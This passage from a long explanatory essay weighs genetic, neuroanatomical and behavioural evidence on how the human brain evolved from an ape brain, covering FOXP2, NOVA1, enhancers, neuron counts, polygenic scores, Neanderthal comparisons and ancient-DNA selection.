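Other methods also detected no recent sweep. Selection may still have favoured the two changes earlier, before the Neanderthal lineage separated. Atkinson and colleagues tested for this by comparing variation within and between species, but the result was inconclusive.

### What mice show about FOXP2

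The mouse protein differs from the human one at three amino acids, two of which changed in the human lineage, so introducing those two changes in mice leaves only one difference. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports that mice with these changes differ from ordinary mice in learning, in the shape of their dendrites, and in how readily their synapses change strength. The affected circuits link the cortex to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that are involved in learning movements. Fisher adds that the effects differ from those of mutations that disable the gene, so the human changes do not simply damage it.

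The results for vocalisation are mixed. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, summarise three studies of mice with the two changes. One reported altered calls in pups. Of the two studies of adults, one found very little difference and the other found differences in call quality when the mice vocalised under more natural conditions.

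*FOXP2* is a language gene in the medical sense that damage to it disrupts speech and language. The two human changes probably affect the brain, but nobody has shown that they helped language to evolve. Other primates share the gene's pattern of activity in the cortex. Common variants in the gene don't seem to explain why some people have better language skills than others. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* tested 13 of them in 812 people and found no association. Fisher expects *FOXP2* to be one part of a very complex explanation.

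### NOVA1, one amino acid

The NOVA1 protein helps determine which parts of an RNA copy neurons keep before making a protein from it. In nearly all living people, its 197th amino acid is valine, whereas most other mammals, and the Neanderthals and Denisovans sequenced so far, have isoleucine. Tajima and colleagues found valine in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. They edited mice to have valine at this position.

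The edited mice grew normally, and their brains were a normal size for their bodies. NOVA1 still attached to RNA in the same way, but the processing of some RNAs changed. These included RNAs from four of the 22 genes listed in databases as associated with vocal behaviour, compared with an average of 0.7 in random samples. This evidence is weakened by the fact that vocal behaviour had the highest share of affected genes among the behaviour categories examined, since the highest of several categories will often stand out by chance.

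The researchers then recorded the animals' ultrasonic calls. When separated from their mothers at seven days old, the edited pups called about as often as ordinary pups, but their simple calls were quieter, and more of their calls with jumps in pitch reached a high frequency. When courting females, the edited adult males made long simple calls at a lower pitch, and the pitch of their highest complex calls varied more.

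What these differences mean for speech is unclear, partly because mice are born with these calls, while people learn to speak. When the researchers played mother mice recordings of both kinds of pup, the mothers showed no preference. The researchers didn't test whether females prefer the courting calls of edited males, and they didn't record the calls of adult females. The calls also changed differently in pups and adults, so the results don't show that the human version improves one particular vocal ability.

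Experiments on human cells have also given conflicting results. One group restored isoleucine in human brain organoids and saw changes in their shape and electrical activity, but another group that made the same edit in different cells did not. Valine isn't new to this family of proteins, since the closely related NOVA2 has it at the matching position in both humans and mice.

Tajima and colleagues also looked for signs of selection. In one test, a signal as strong as the one they found had a 4.6% probability of arising by chance. They call this result only suggestive because they had tried several tests. Another test, with a probability of 1.9%, estimated the variant's advantage at about 0.08% per generation. If that estimate is right, selection could have spread the variant over thousands of generations, even though its benefit was far too small to measure in a few dozen mice.

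### Why so few non-coding changes have a known effect

*FOXP2* and *NOVA1* at least have proteins whose job biologists partly know. A changed enhancer is harder to study. More than 20 years after the first human genome, the handful of human-specific non-coding changes that Song and colleagues link to a trait consists of HARE5 and three others:

- Human DNA contains a repeated sequence in *CACNA1C*, a gene for a calcium channel, that affects how neurons respond to stimulation.
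- Changes in an enhancer of the gene *En1* contributed to the evolution of human temperature regulation.
- The human version of HAR2 alters gene activity in mice. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* explains that it affects the gene *Gbx2* in a way that suggests a role in the evolution of limbs.

Only HARE5 and the *CACNA1C* repeat concern the brain, but the number of such cases is slowly growing. For example, *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer* (Mosti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human version of another enhancer, HAR1984, promotes the production of neurons.

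Experiments on single enhancers face the same obstacles as the mass screens. An enhancer's target gene and the cells in which it works are often unknown, and its effect may be small or depend on other human changes. HARE5 was easier to study in all these respects. It was near a gene already linked to brain growth, was very active at a known stage in the mouse cortex, and had an effect in mice that was just large enough to measure. Biologists chose it partly for these reasons, so we can't assume it is typical of the thousands of HARs.

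### Small effects and joint effects

Editing a genome one place at a time can prove that a change causes an effect, which comparing genomes can't do. If two groups of mice differ only in the enhancer HARE5 and one group has a larger cortex, the difference in HARE5 is the cause. The proof applies only to the species, tissue and stage of development tested. The human DNA letters might have had a larger or smaller effect in an ancestral ape.

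The method is much better at finding large effects than small ones. Even with HARE5, the difference in newborn mice was too small to be statistically significant. The number of animals needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many mice. Few laboratories could do that for one enhancer, let alone for thousands. We would therefore expect few confirmed changes whether most human changes have small effects or none. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* likewise leaves open whether a given trait evolved through a few large changes or many small ones.

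Single edits also miss changes that only work together. Suppose one change produces more neurons, which die unless a second change supplies a growth factor. Adding either change alone to a mouse would have no lasting effect, and researchers would dismiss both. Testing every pair is impractical, since the 3,171 known HARs alone form about five million pairs. Putting chimpanzee letters into human cells avoids part of the problem, because the other human changes are already there. In the example, reversing either change would reduce the number of neurons. But cells in a dish can't show whether a change affects learning or speech.

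## Comparing brains, cells and behaviour

Most of the genetic changes that biologists have tied to the human brain alter how many neurons it produces or how fast they mature. If human intelligence mainly needs more neurons of the kinds apes already have, a few such changes could account for much of it. If it needs new kinds of cells or new connections, it probably took more changes. Comparing adult human and chimpanzee brains helps show which is closer to the truth.

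### Counting neurons

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 400 g. Until recently nobody had counted the neurons in either. Textbooks gave 100 billion for humans, but Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that none of the senior colleagues she asked could name a source for that number.

SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes the method she developed. She hardens brain tissue with formaldehyde, then mashes it with detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact. Each neuron has one nucleus, so she can count neurons without untangling their branches. One dye makes all the nuclei visible, and a second marks those from neurons. She counts the nuclei in a small drop and scales the count up to the whole volume.

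The method seems reliable. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compares it with counts from thin slices in the main visual area of the chimpanzee cortex. The method gave 658 million neurons and the slices gave 695 million, a difference of about 5%.

| | Human | Chimpanzee | Where the chimpanzee figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1,508 g | about 400 g | Measurement |
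| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 28 billion | Prediction from brain mass |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 7.4 billion | Count of one hemisphere, doubled |

The cortical neuron count for chimpanzees comes from a single animal. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) sampled 742 places in one hemisphere and estimated that it contained 3.7 billion neurons. Doubling this number to cover the whole cortex assumes that the other hemisphere is similar.

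The human figure is uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and within each study some people had at least twice as many as others. Depending on which average we use, humans have 1.4 to 2.8 times as many cortical neurons as the one chimpanzee.

### The primate scaling rule

Herculano-Houzel found that the relationship between brain size and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. Across rodent species, larger brains also have larger neurons, and brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. Across primates the exponent is 1.056, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times as heavy.

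Suzana Herculano-Houzel derived a rule relating brain mass to neuron number from non-human primates, then applied it to humans. Under this rule, a primate brain of 1.5 kg should have 93 billion neurons, and the count in humans was 86 billion. A rodent brain of that mass would have about 12 billion. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. On this view, our mental abilities may come simply from having the most neurons.

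The figure of 28 billion neurons for chimpanzees is a prediction from the same kind of rule. Entering a brain mass of 400 g into the 2009 version gives about 27 billion. The threefold difference in total neurons between humans and chimpanzees is therefore not evidence for the rule, because the chimpanzee figure assumes it.

The rule also fits the whole brain better than it fits the cortex, the part most relevant to intelligence. Of the brain's 86 billion neurons, 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement and works with the cortex on other tasks. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons in the cortex, but the count was 16 billion, 36% fewer. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, which seems to understate the gap.

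A comparison with the chimpanzee raises the same doubt. The chimpanzee cortex makes up 73% of brain mass, or about 290 g. It has 7.4 billion neurons, or 25 million per gram, compared with 13 million per gram in humans. Both masses include the white matter, the long-distance wiring beneath the surface, so some of the difference is due to extra wiring in humans. The small samples may also explain some of it. But if the difference is real, the human cortex is not just more of the same tissue.

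The anthropologist Robert Barton told SAPIENS he accepts that primates pack neurons more densely than other mammals but wants more data before he believes the trend itself differs. Herculano-Houzel had studied only about a dozen of several hundred primate species.

Even with these doubts, the increase is easy to obtain in principle. Going from 7.4 to 16 billion cortical neurons takes 1.1 doublings, and going from 28 to 86 billion neurons in the whole brain takes 1.6, so one or two more rounds of early division by the neural progenitors would be enough.

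### The same kinds of cell

Human and chimpanzee brains could also differ in the kinds of cell they contain. Biologists identify these kinds by separating the nuclei in brain tissue, reading the RNA in each, and using a computer to group cells with similar active genes. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features* (Jorstad, Song and colleagues, 2023) used this method on more than 570,000 nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, a part of the cortex that helps people understand language. The tissue came from seven humans, seven chimpanzees, four gorillas, three macaques and three marmosets.

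The team found 57 cell types that all five species share. The proportions of these types and their layers in the cortex were also very similar in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. The first analysis, which treated each species separately, had split the human cells into 151 groups and the chimpanzee cells into 109. But the team had sampled one human layer more heavily than the others, which makes rare groups easier to find, so the higher count may not mean that humans have more types.

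Similarly, *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* reports that several atlases of this kind found no type of cortical neuron entirely specific to humans. Von Economo neurons were once thought to be unique to humans but were later found in other mammals. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the more recently discovered rosehip neuron may not be unique to humans either, because researchers had compared humans only with mice.

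The differences lie in how active genes are within each shared cell type. In astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons and their synapses, Jorstad and colleagues found 1,189 genes whose activity in humans differed from that in both chimpanzees and gorillas. The equivalent numbers were 787 for chimpanzees and 617 for gorillas. They also found that chimpanzee neurons are more similar in gene activity to gorilla neurons than to human neurons, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans. Gene activity in neurons therefore seems to have changed faster in the human lineage.

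The number of genes that differ depends on how they are counted. Jorstad and colleagues conclude that only a few hundred genes have a human-specific pattern across cell types. Tasoff (2025), in *It's all about expression*, describes a study that found differences in 5–10% of 25,000 genes when it compared broad types of brain cell, and in 12–15% (up to 3,750 genes) when it compared subtypes. Comparing subtypes reveals differences that cancel out when the subtypes are averaged together.

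Klavert, Radjabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks*, compared the prefrontal cortex of three human infants, two chimpanzee infants and two newborn macaques. They found 12,908 changes in gene activity specific to human infants. These changes involve only 5,840 genes, because a gene is counted once for each cell type in which it changed.

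The same count for chimpanzee infants was 12,748, so a total in the thousands is weak evidence of what intelligence required. Most of these changes are probably neutral, as Song and colleagues warn about such differences in general, and many must be indirect.

The location of the changes is a better sign that some of them mattered. Jorstad and colleagues found that 15–40% of the genes with human-specific activity, depending on the cell type, lie near a human accelerated region or a conserved stretch of DNA that humans have lost. Genes involved in synapses were especially common among them. Being near such a region doesn't prove that the region controls the gene, but the result gives biologists a shorter list to test.

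### Growing for longer

If the cell types are the same, humans' larger number of neurons must come from differences in how long and how fast the progenitors divide. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* estimates that humans have about 8 billion more cortical neurons than other great apes. The human cortex produces its neurons over roughly 112 days, so the difference averages almost 3 million extra neurons an hour.

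Brain organoids grown from ape and human cells suggest that the two kinds of brain begin to differ very early in development. The progenitor cells that produce neurons are wide at first, but before they start making neurons they become long and thin and divide less often. In 2021 Silvia Benito-Kwiecinski, Madeline Lancaster and colleagues reported that human progenitors make this change later than those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which gives them more time to multiply. The gene *ZEB2* promotes the change. Switching it on early in human organoids made the progenitors look like an ape's, and the opposite intervention in ape organoids made them look more human. Song and colleagues cite *ZEB2* as one of the few cases in which researchers have tested how a difference in gene activity affects progenitor numbers.

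The experiment shows that a difference in the timing of one gene can change the size of the tissue. It doesn't identify the DNA change that delayed *ZEB2* in humans, so nobody can yet say how many bits the delay required.

Differences in the speed of division are harder to interpret. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that one phase of the progenitors' cell cycle lasts 17.5 hours in human organoids and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee organoids. (The paper calls this phase "S-phase metaphase", which combines two separate phases. The length makes sense only for S phase, when the cell copies its DNA.) A longer cycle would by itself produce fewer cells, but the paper attributes the larger human brain to progenitors going through more rounds of division.

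Apart from such differences, the progenitors of the two species are much alike. *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* reports a statistical analysis of gene activity in single cells. The largest difference was between progenitors and neurons, and the second largest was between humans and chimpanzees.

Human neurons also take longer to mature after they form. According to Song and colleagues, neuron maturation and myelin growth both continue into the third decade of life in people. Klavert and colleagues found that immature myelin-producing cells make up about 5% of the brain's supporting cells in a human's first year and 0.4% in adults. Chimpanzee and macaque infants have these immature cells too. A longer period of development gives experience more time to shape the connections between neurons, but it does not require a new kind of cell.

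### Connections that size does not explain

The best evidence that the human brain was reorganised comes from its wiring. Researchers can map the large bundles of nerve fibres in a living or preserved brain with a scanner that detects which way water moves, because water moves more easily along fibres than across them. Preuss reports that the first such comparisons of humans, chimpanzees and macaques found specifically human features in the connections between association areas, the regions that combine information from different senses and support complex thought.

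One of these specialisations is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle that connects the frontal and temporal lobes and is important for language. James Rilling and colleagues found in 2008 that in humans it has a prominent branch into the temporal lobe, and that this branch is much smaller or absent in the other two species. The branch reaches the middle temporal gyrus, the region that Jorstad and colleagues sampled. Species can therefore have the same cell types in the same proportions and still differ in their long-distance connections.

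It is less clear whether the prefrontal cortex grew out of proportion to the rest. Three measurements give three answers:

- An old estimate by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, quoted in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, makes it nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees.
- Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that its share of the cortex's grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies lie, is at most 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Its share of the white matter is 1.7 times as large.
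- *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that it has about 8% of the cortical neurons in humans and in other primates alike.

The last two findings can both be true, because a region can keep the same share of the neurons and still gain a larger share of the wiring. The studies may also use different boundaries for the prefrontal cortex.

Some of this growth could accompany a larger brain. Donahue and colleagues also give human-to-macaque ratios, from which we can work out how chimpanzees compare with macaques. The prefrontal share of grey matter is about 1.6 times as large in chimpanzees as in macaques, and 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, so the human increase looks like the continuation of a trend. For the prefrontal share of white matter, the ratios are about 1.4 and then 1.7. Brain size alone does not explain this larger second increase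 well, because a chimpanzee's brain is more than five times as heavy as a macaque's, while ours is less than four times as heavy as a chimpanzee's.

The connections of single neurons differ mainly in degree between humans and chimpanzees. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports that chimpanzee neurons had more complex branches in the prefrontal cortex than in other regions, as earlier studies had found in humans and macaques. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, human neurons have longer, more branched dendrites than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area that researchers have compared. Longer dendrites take up more space, which may be one reason a gram of human cortex contains fewer neurons.

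The people scanned had been talking for most of their lives, and learning can change white matter. Part of the difference in the language pathways could therefore result from using language, and that part would need no extra genetic information.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Comparing behaviour is another way to choose between the two views. Humans should do better than other apes at every kind of problem if they simply have a more powerful ape brain, but only at some kinds if their brains have special-purpose changes.

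The best-known test comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, which Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published in 2007. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, judging quantities and using tools. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following a person's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

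The children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct on the physical tasks, and the orangutans averaged 59%. The children averaged about 74% on the social tasks, and the two ape species averaged between 33% and 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved particular social skills that let children learn from their culture, rather than a higher general intelligence that helps equally with everything.

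Frans de Waal and three other primatologists objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair. The experimenters were human, so only the children were reading signals from their own species. That could lower the apes' scores on the social tasks while barely affecting their scores on the physical ones, which is the pattern the study found.

Upbringing also explains at least part of the social gap. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues compared apes raised in ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes raised in close communication with people. The apes raised with people did better, especially on communication, and their results were very similar to those of the children in the 2007 study. This doesn't make the species equal, because a child of two and a half has far more development ahead than an adult ape.

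In 2012, Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the great apes on most of it. Chimpanzees beat the macaques at spatial problems and tool use but at none of the social tasks. A chimpanzee's brain is several times the size of a macaque's, so the battery is evidently not very sensitive to whatever a larger brain provides. The children's failure to beat the chimpanzees at physical tasks is therefore only weak evidence that scaling up a brain has no general benefit.

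Larger brains did go with better self-control in a study described in SAPIENS. Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species, 23 of them primates. One task put food behind a transparent barrier, much like the test given to the *SRGAP2C* monkeys. Absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain size relative to the body, though the data were scattered. Herculano-Houzel later found that the number of cortical neurons predicted success about as well as brain volume did. Self-control is one component of intelligence, and a trend across living primates may not extend to language or mathematics, which only humans have.

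### A larger ape brain or a rearranged one

The evidence on cells strongly favours the view that the human brain is a scaled-up ape brain. Humans and other apes share the same types of brain cell in nearly the same proportions, and the total number of neurons in the human brain is close to what the primate scaling rule predicts. The human cortex has more areas, but this need not mean a new design. SAPIENS gives about 100 areas for a galago, a small primate, 170 for a marmoset, 270 for a macaque and 360 for a human, so the number was rising with brain size long before the human lineage existed.

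On this reading, the genetic information required could be very small. Dozens of changes like those in HARE5 would take only a few hundred bytes, and the duplicated genes that enlarge the cortex require just as little information. A larger brain also needs more energy. Humans have 58 billion more neurons than Herculano-Houzel estimates for chimpanzees, and at her rate of 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the extra neurons need about 350 kilocalories a day. Genetic changes to the gut or metabolism may have helped to supply this energy, but Herculano-Houzel thinks much of it came from cooking, which does not have to be encoded in DNA.

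The wiring fits this reading less well. To strengthen one pathway without strengthening all of them, development has to treat particular brain regions differently, which probably means changing the enhancers that act in those regions. If 1,000 enhancers changed and each took 73 bits to specify, as the changes in HARE5 do, the total would be about 9 kilobytes. With 10,000 it would be about 91 kilobytes, which is hundreds of times as much as the scaled-up brain needs but still well below the 0.7 megabytes for all the strictly defined human substitutions in likely regulatory DNA.

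These enhancer counts are only illustrative. Growing nerve fibres follow chemical signals that evolved long before humans, so a small change in one signal might redirect a whole bundle. But a tract might instead need many changes, each with little effect. Researchers have not traced the human branch of the arcuate fasciculus to particular letters of DNA, so the number of bits needed to specify it is unknown.

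Both readings are probably partly right. The human brain seems to have about twice as many cortical neurons as the chimpanzee brain, of the same types but slower to mature, and some connections between association areas seem to have grown more than the rest. The two readings therefore differ mainly over how much of the human advantage comes from those connections. If most of it does, the few hundred bytes that could enlarge a brain would leave out most of what evolution had to add.

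## Genetic variation among people and extinct humans

Thousands of genetic variants affect brain size and test performance in people today, and each explains very little of the difference between people. If a few variants explained most of it, it would be easier to believe that a few changes turned an ape's mind into a human one.

### Thousands of variants of small effect

A genome-wide association study tests millions of common single-letter variants in a large group of people. For each variant, researchers check whether people with more copies of a given letter have more of some trait on average. With so many tests, chance alone would produce many false associations, so researchers count an association only if the probability of chance producing one at least as strong is below one in 20 million.

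Finding genetic variants associated with schooling takes very large samples. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large study of schooling, in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants, which explained about 0.02% of the differences between people. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and Wang (2022) analysed 3,037,499 people and found 3,952 variants. One more copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 extra weeks of schooling. Even the variants with the largest effects each explain only about 0.04% of the variation, so explaining all of it would take 2,500 variants of that size.

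Researchers study schooling because it is easy to record, but it depends on much besides mental ability. Far fewer people have taken comparable mental tests or had a brain scan. According to *Multi-Ancestry Transcriptome-Wide Association Studies of Cognitive Function*, the largest study of general cognitive function available in 2025 covered 300,486 people. *Genomic analysis of intracranial and subcortical brain volumes yields polygenic scores* (García-Marín, Campos and colleagues, 2024) examined the volumes of the space inside the skull and of nine structures deep in the brain. *Genetic Links Between Subcortical Brain Morphometry and Suicide Attempt Risk* reports that this sample included up to 74,898 people.

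| Trait | People | Associations found |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 3,037,499 | 3,952 variants |
| General cognitive function | 300,486 | 148 regions of the genome |
| Volume inside the skull and of nine deep structures | up to 74,898 | 254 regions of the genome |

Smaller samples detect fewer variants, so the shorter lists don't mean that fewer variants affect cognition or brain volume. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* raised the number of regions to 3,842 by combining data on six traits related to cognition.

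A polygenic score is the sum of a person's genetic variants, weighted by their estimated effects on a trait. Okbay and colleagues' score explains 12–16% of the variation in schooling. For intelligence, Savage (2018) combined data from 14 groups of people. A score based on the results predicts about 5% of the variation among adults, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*.

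### Comparing members of a family

A variant can be associated with more schooling without affecting the brain of the person who carries it. Parents who carry it may have had more schooling and provide a different home environment. The variant may also be common in a place with better schools. People tend to choose partners with similar schooling, so variants that increase schooling accumulate in the same families, which makes the effect of each one look larger than it is.

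Comparing members of a family largely removes these influences. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so the genetic differences between siblings are due to chance. Okbay and colleagues found that the direct effect of their schooling score was only 56% of its effect in the population. The figure was 82% for a cognitive performance score and 91% for a height score.

Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, used family data to estimate how much of the variation in traits is explained by common genetic variants. For schooling, the estimate fell from about 14% to 7% when they counted only direct effects. For cognitive performance, it was 19% either way, although an earlier family study had found a fall from 24% to 14%. These corrections reduce the estimated effects of many variants,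 but they don't reveal a few variants with large effects.

A more serious limitation of association studies for explaining human origins is that they can test only positions where people still differ. Everyone has the duplicated gene *SRGAP2C*, for example, so these studies can't measure its effect. Selection also tends to spread very useful variants to everyone and to remove very harmful ones, leaving mostly variants with small effects. The variation among living people therefore shows that a great many positions can affect the human brain, but not that the changes that spread to the whole species had equally small effects.

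### A human brain the size of a chimpanzee's

Rare mutations can have much larger effects than common variants. In primary microcephaly, a child inherits two faulty copies of a single gene and is born with a very small brain. The cortex is especially small, but its structure is largely normal. The gene is most often *ASPM*, which helps neural progenitors divide into two new progenitors. In severe cases the adult brain weighs about 400 g, roughly as much as a chimpanzee's.

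People with the condition usually have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. Abilities vary widely, but many learn to speak and to look after themselves. No chimpanzee has learned to speak, even when raised by people.

So a small brain alone does not give a person an ape's mind, and language must depend partly on something other than brain size. The number of neurons is unlikely to be the explanation, because a 400 g human brain would have fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee's if they were as loosely packed as in an ordinary human brain. The wiring between association areas and the slow maturation of human neurons are more likely explanations.

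Microcephaly also shows that brain size can depend on one gene. One wrong letter in *ASPM* can make a person's brain a kilogram smaller, just as one faulty part can stop a car, but we can't infer from this how many changes it took to add that kilogram. Apes have *ASPM* too, and Hawks notes in *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?* that both *ASPM* and another microcephaly gene, *MCPH1*, show repeated amino acid changes in human ancestors. According to Song and colleagues, nobody has yet tested what the human-specific changes in *ASPM* do.

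### Neanderthals and Denisovans

The lineage of Neanderthals and Denisovans separated from ours between 300,000 and a million years ago. Song and colleagues note that modern humans' brains are no larger than those of these extinct humans, so the changes that tripled brain size must have happened before the split or in both lineages. Comparing their genomes with ours isolates the most recent changes in our lineage.

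Kay Prüfer, Svante Pääbo and colleagues published the first high-quality Neanderthal genome in 2014. They found 31,389 single-letter changes that all or nearly all living people share but that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. Only 96 of the changes that seemed universal alter an amino acid, and these affect 87 proteins. Listing all 31,389 changes would take about 75 kilobytes, and the 96 about 330 bytes.

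The list is short partly because a new variant usually takes a very long time to spread to everyone by chance. Two populations can differ in a trait without any fixed genetic differences, if many variants are somewhat more common in one than in the other. A short list of fixed changes therefore can't rule out a polygenic difference between modern humans and Neanderthals.

Modern humans who left Africa interbred with Neanderthals about 50,000 years ago, and their descendants still carry some Neanderthal DNA. A few long stretches of their genomes have none, perhaps because selection removed it. One of these stretches contains *FOXP2*, but the Neanderthal FOXP2 protein has the same two amino acid changes as ours. If selection did remove Neanderthal DNA there, it probably acted on something else in the region.

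### The dispute over TKTL1

The best-known protein on the list is TKTL1. Nearly all living people have the amino acid arginine at a position where Neanderthals, Denisovans and other apes have lysine. In 2022, Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put each version into the developing cortex of mice. The modern version increased the number of basal radial glia, the progenitors that *ARHGAP11B* also affects, but the Neanderthal version did not. Human brain organoids with the Neanderthal version had fewer of these progenitors and fewer neurons. The researchers concluded that modern humans probably produced more neurons in the frontal part of the cortex than Neanderthals did.

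Roberto Herai, Katerina Semendeferi and Alysson Muotri replied in 2023 that some living people have the Neanderthal version, so it can't explain the difference between modern and Neanderthal minds. Pinson and colleagues answered that they already knew of these people, who have no obvious abnormality. They maintained that the change increases the number of neurons during development, but said its effects on the adult brain were a separate question.

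A few people can be expected to carry the Neanderthal version of *TKTL1*, because hardly any letter of the genome can be the same in all eight billion people. Each person has about 50 new mutations, and Song and colleagues calculate that every letter mutates in more than 100 people in the current generation. The carriers' apparently normal health is more informative than their existence, because *TKTL1* is on the X chromosome, so a man who inherits the Neanderthal version has no other copy of the gene. Unless subtle effects have gone unnoticed, the change made at most a modest difference to the adult mind, much as the change in *NOVA1* made a modest difference to mouse calls.

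### Ten thousand years of selection in one region

Researchers can use ancient DNA to track how common genetic variants were at different times. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people.

Migration is the main difficulty in detecting selection. When herders from the steppe spread across Europe about 4,500 years ago, nearly every variant changed in frequency, whether or not it was useful. Akbari and colleagues therefore used the genetic similarity between individuals to predict how common each variant should be in each population, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If a variant becomes steadily more common in many separate populations, selection is the likely cause.

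They found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection, mostly over the last 10,000 years. (Song and colleagues cite 347, the count in an earlier version of the study.) The raw test produced far too many strong signals, so the team set a threshold using variants already linked to traits in living people, and the count depends on that threshold. They checked the method in simulations without directional selection. Selection accounted for only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency.

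Variants linked to immunity and blood were several times more common among the strongest signals of selection than among comparable variants elsewhere. The team found no such excess for psychiatric or behavioural traits. But polygenic scores, which combine the effects of many variants, rose over 10,000 years by 0.74 standard deviations for intelligence tests and 0.63 for schooling. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. The signals for schooling, income and intelligence disappeared only when the team removed between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome, as we would expect if selection acted weakly on very many variants.

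The schooling result could still be misleading, because confounding in association studies can bias tests for polygenic selection in ancient DNA, as Tan and colleagues note. For example, Akbari and colleagues saw an enormous change in the score for height before they corrected for ancestry, and no significant change afterwards. The schooling result held up when they used effects measured in East Asians, which is a harder test because East Asians' population history is largely separate. With effects measured within families, which are less precise, the evidence was in the same direction but much weaker.

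The trait that selection favoured is less clear. Intelligence tests did not exist in the Bronze Age, and few people went to school. Many of the same variants are also associated with lower body fat, and the genetic score for brain volume showed no sign of selection. In Dwarkesh's interview *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, David Reich, one of the study's leaders, speculated that selection may have favoured a tendency to plan or to delay rewards. He also pointed to Iceland, where the score for schooling fell during the twentieth century, perhaps because people with higher scores had children later.

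Results from other studies are mixed. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also found a rise in a score for general cognition among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, but the part of the score from HAQERs, the regions that changed fastest in early human evolution, stayed the same. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no overall selection on dyslexia variants over 15,000 years, but it used only 104 variants and could easily have missed a weak trend.

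All three results rely on European or West Eurasian data, so they can't show what happened to humanity as a whole. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) have begun to extend such work to Asia, Africa and the Americas, but they found only 31 signals of selection in data from 7,244 people across five regions.

Ten thousand years is also about a six-hundredth of the time since the split from chimpanzees. If the intelligence score had risen at the same rate throughout, it would have risen by more than 400 standard deviations, which is absurd. Selection on the trait must usually have been weaker, or have changed direction. Akbari and colleagues found such reversals at single genes. One variant of *TYK2* that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9%, then fell to 3% over the last 3,000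 years.

### The claim of two pulses

Ilan Libedinsky and colleagues tried to date the evolution of human cognition from the ages of genetic variants in living people. They looked up estimates of when each of more than 60,000 variants from association studies first arose. The ages formed two peaks, one about 1.1 million years ago and a higher one about 55,000 years ago. Variants linked to the brain and cognition tended to be young, which some readers took as evidence of a recent burst of brain evolution.

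Hawks objects that a recent peak would appear even if none of the variants had any effect. New mutations arise constantly and most soon disappear, so most variants in any population are young. Variants linked to traits include proportionally fewer young ones, because association studies have trouble detecting rare variants, which tend to be young, and selection removes many harmful variants before they become common. Detection methods can also create age differences between traits, since studies of psychiatric disorders search more intensively for rare variants than studies of height do.

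This criticism seems decisive against the recent pulse. The method also misses the changes that all humans share, which matter most for the comparison with apes, because it dates only variants that some people still lack.

### Many changes that specify little

If human intelligence is highly polygenic, a list of famous genes greatly undercounts the changes behind it. The three best-studied duplicated genes take about 100 bytes to describe. Listing 3,952 variants, the number Okbay and colleagues linked to schooling, would take about 11 kilobytes, and larger studies would find more.

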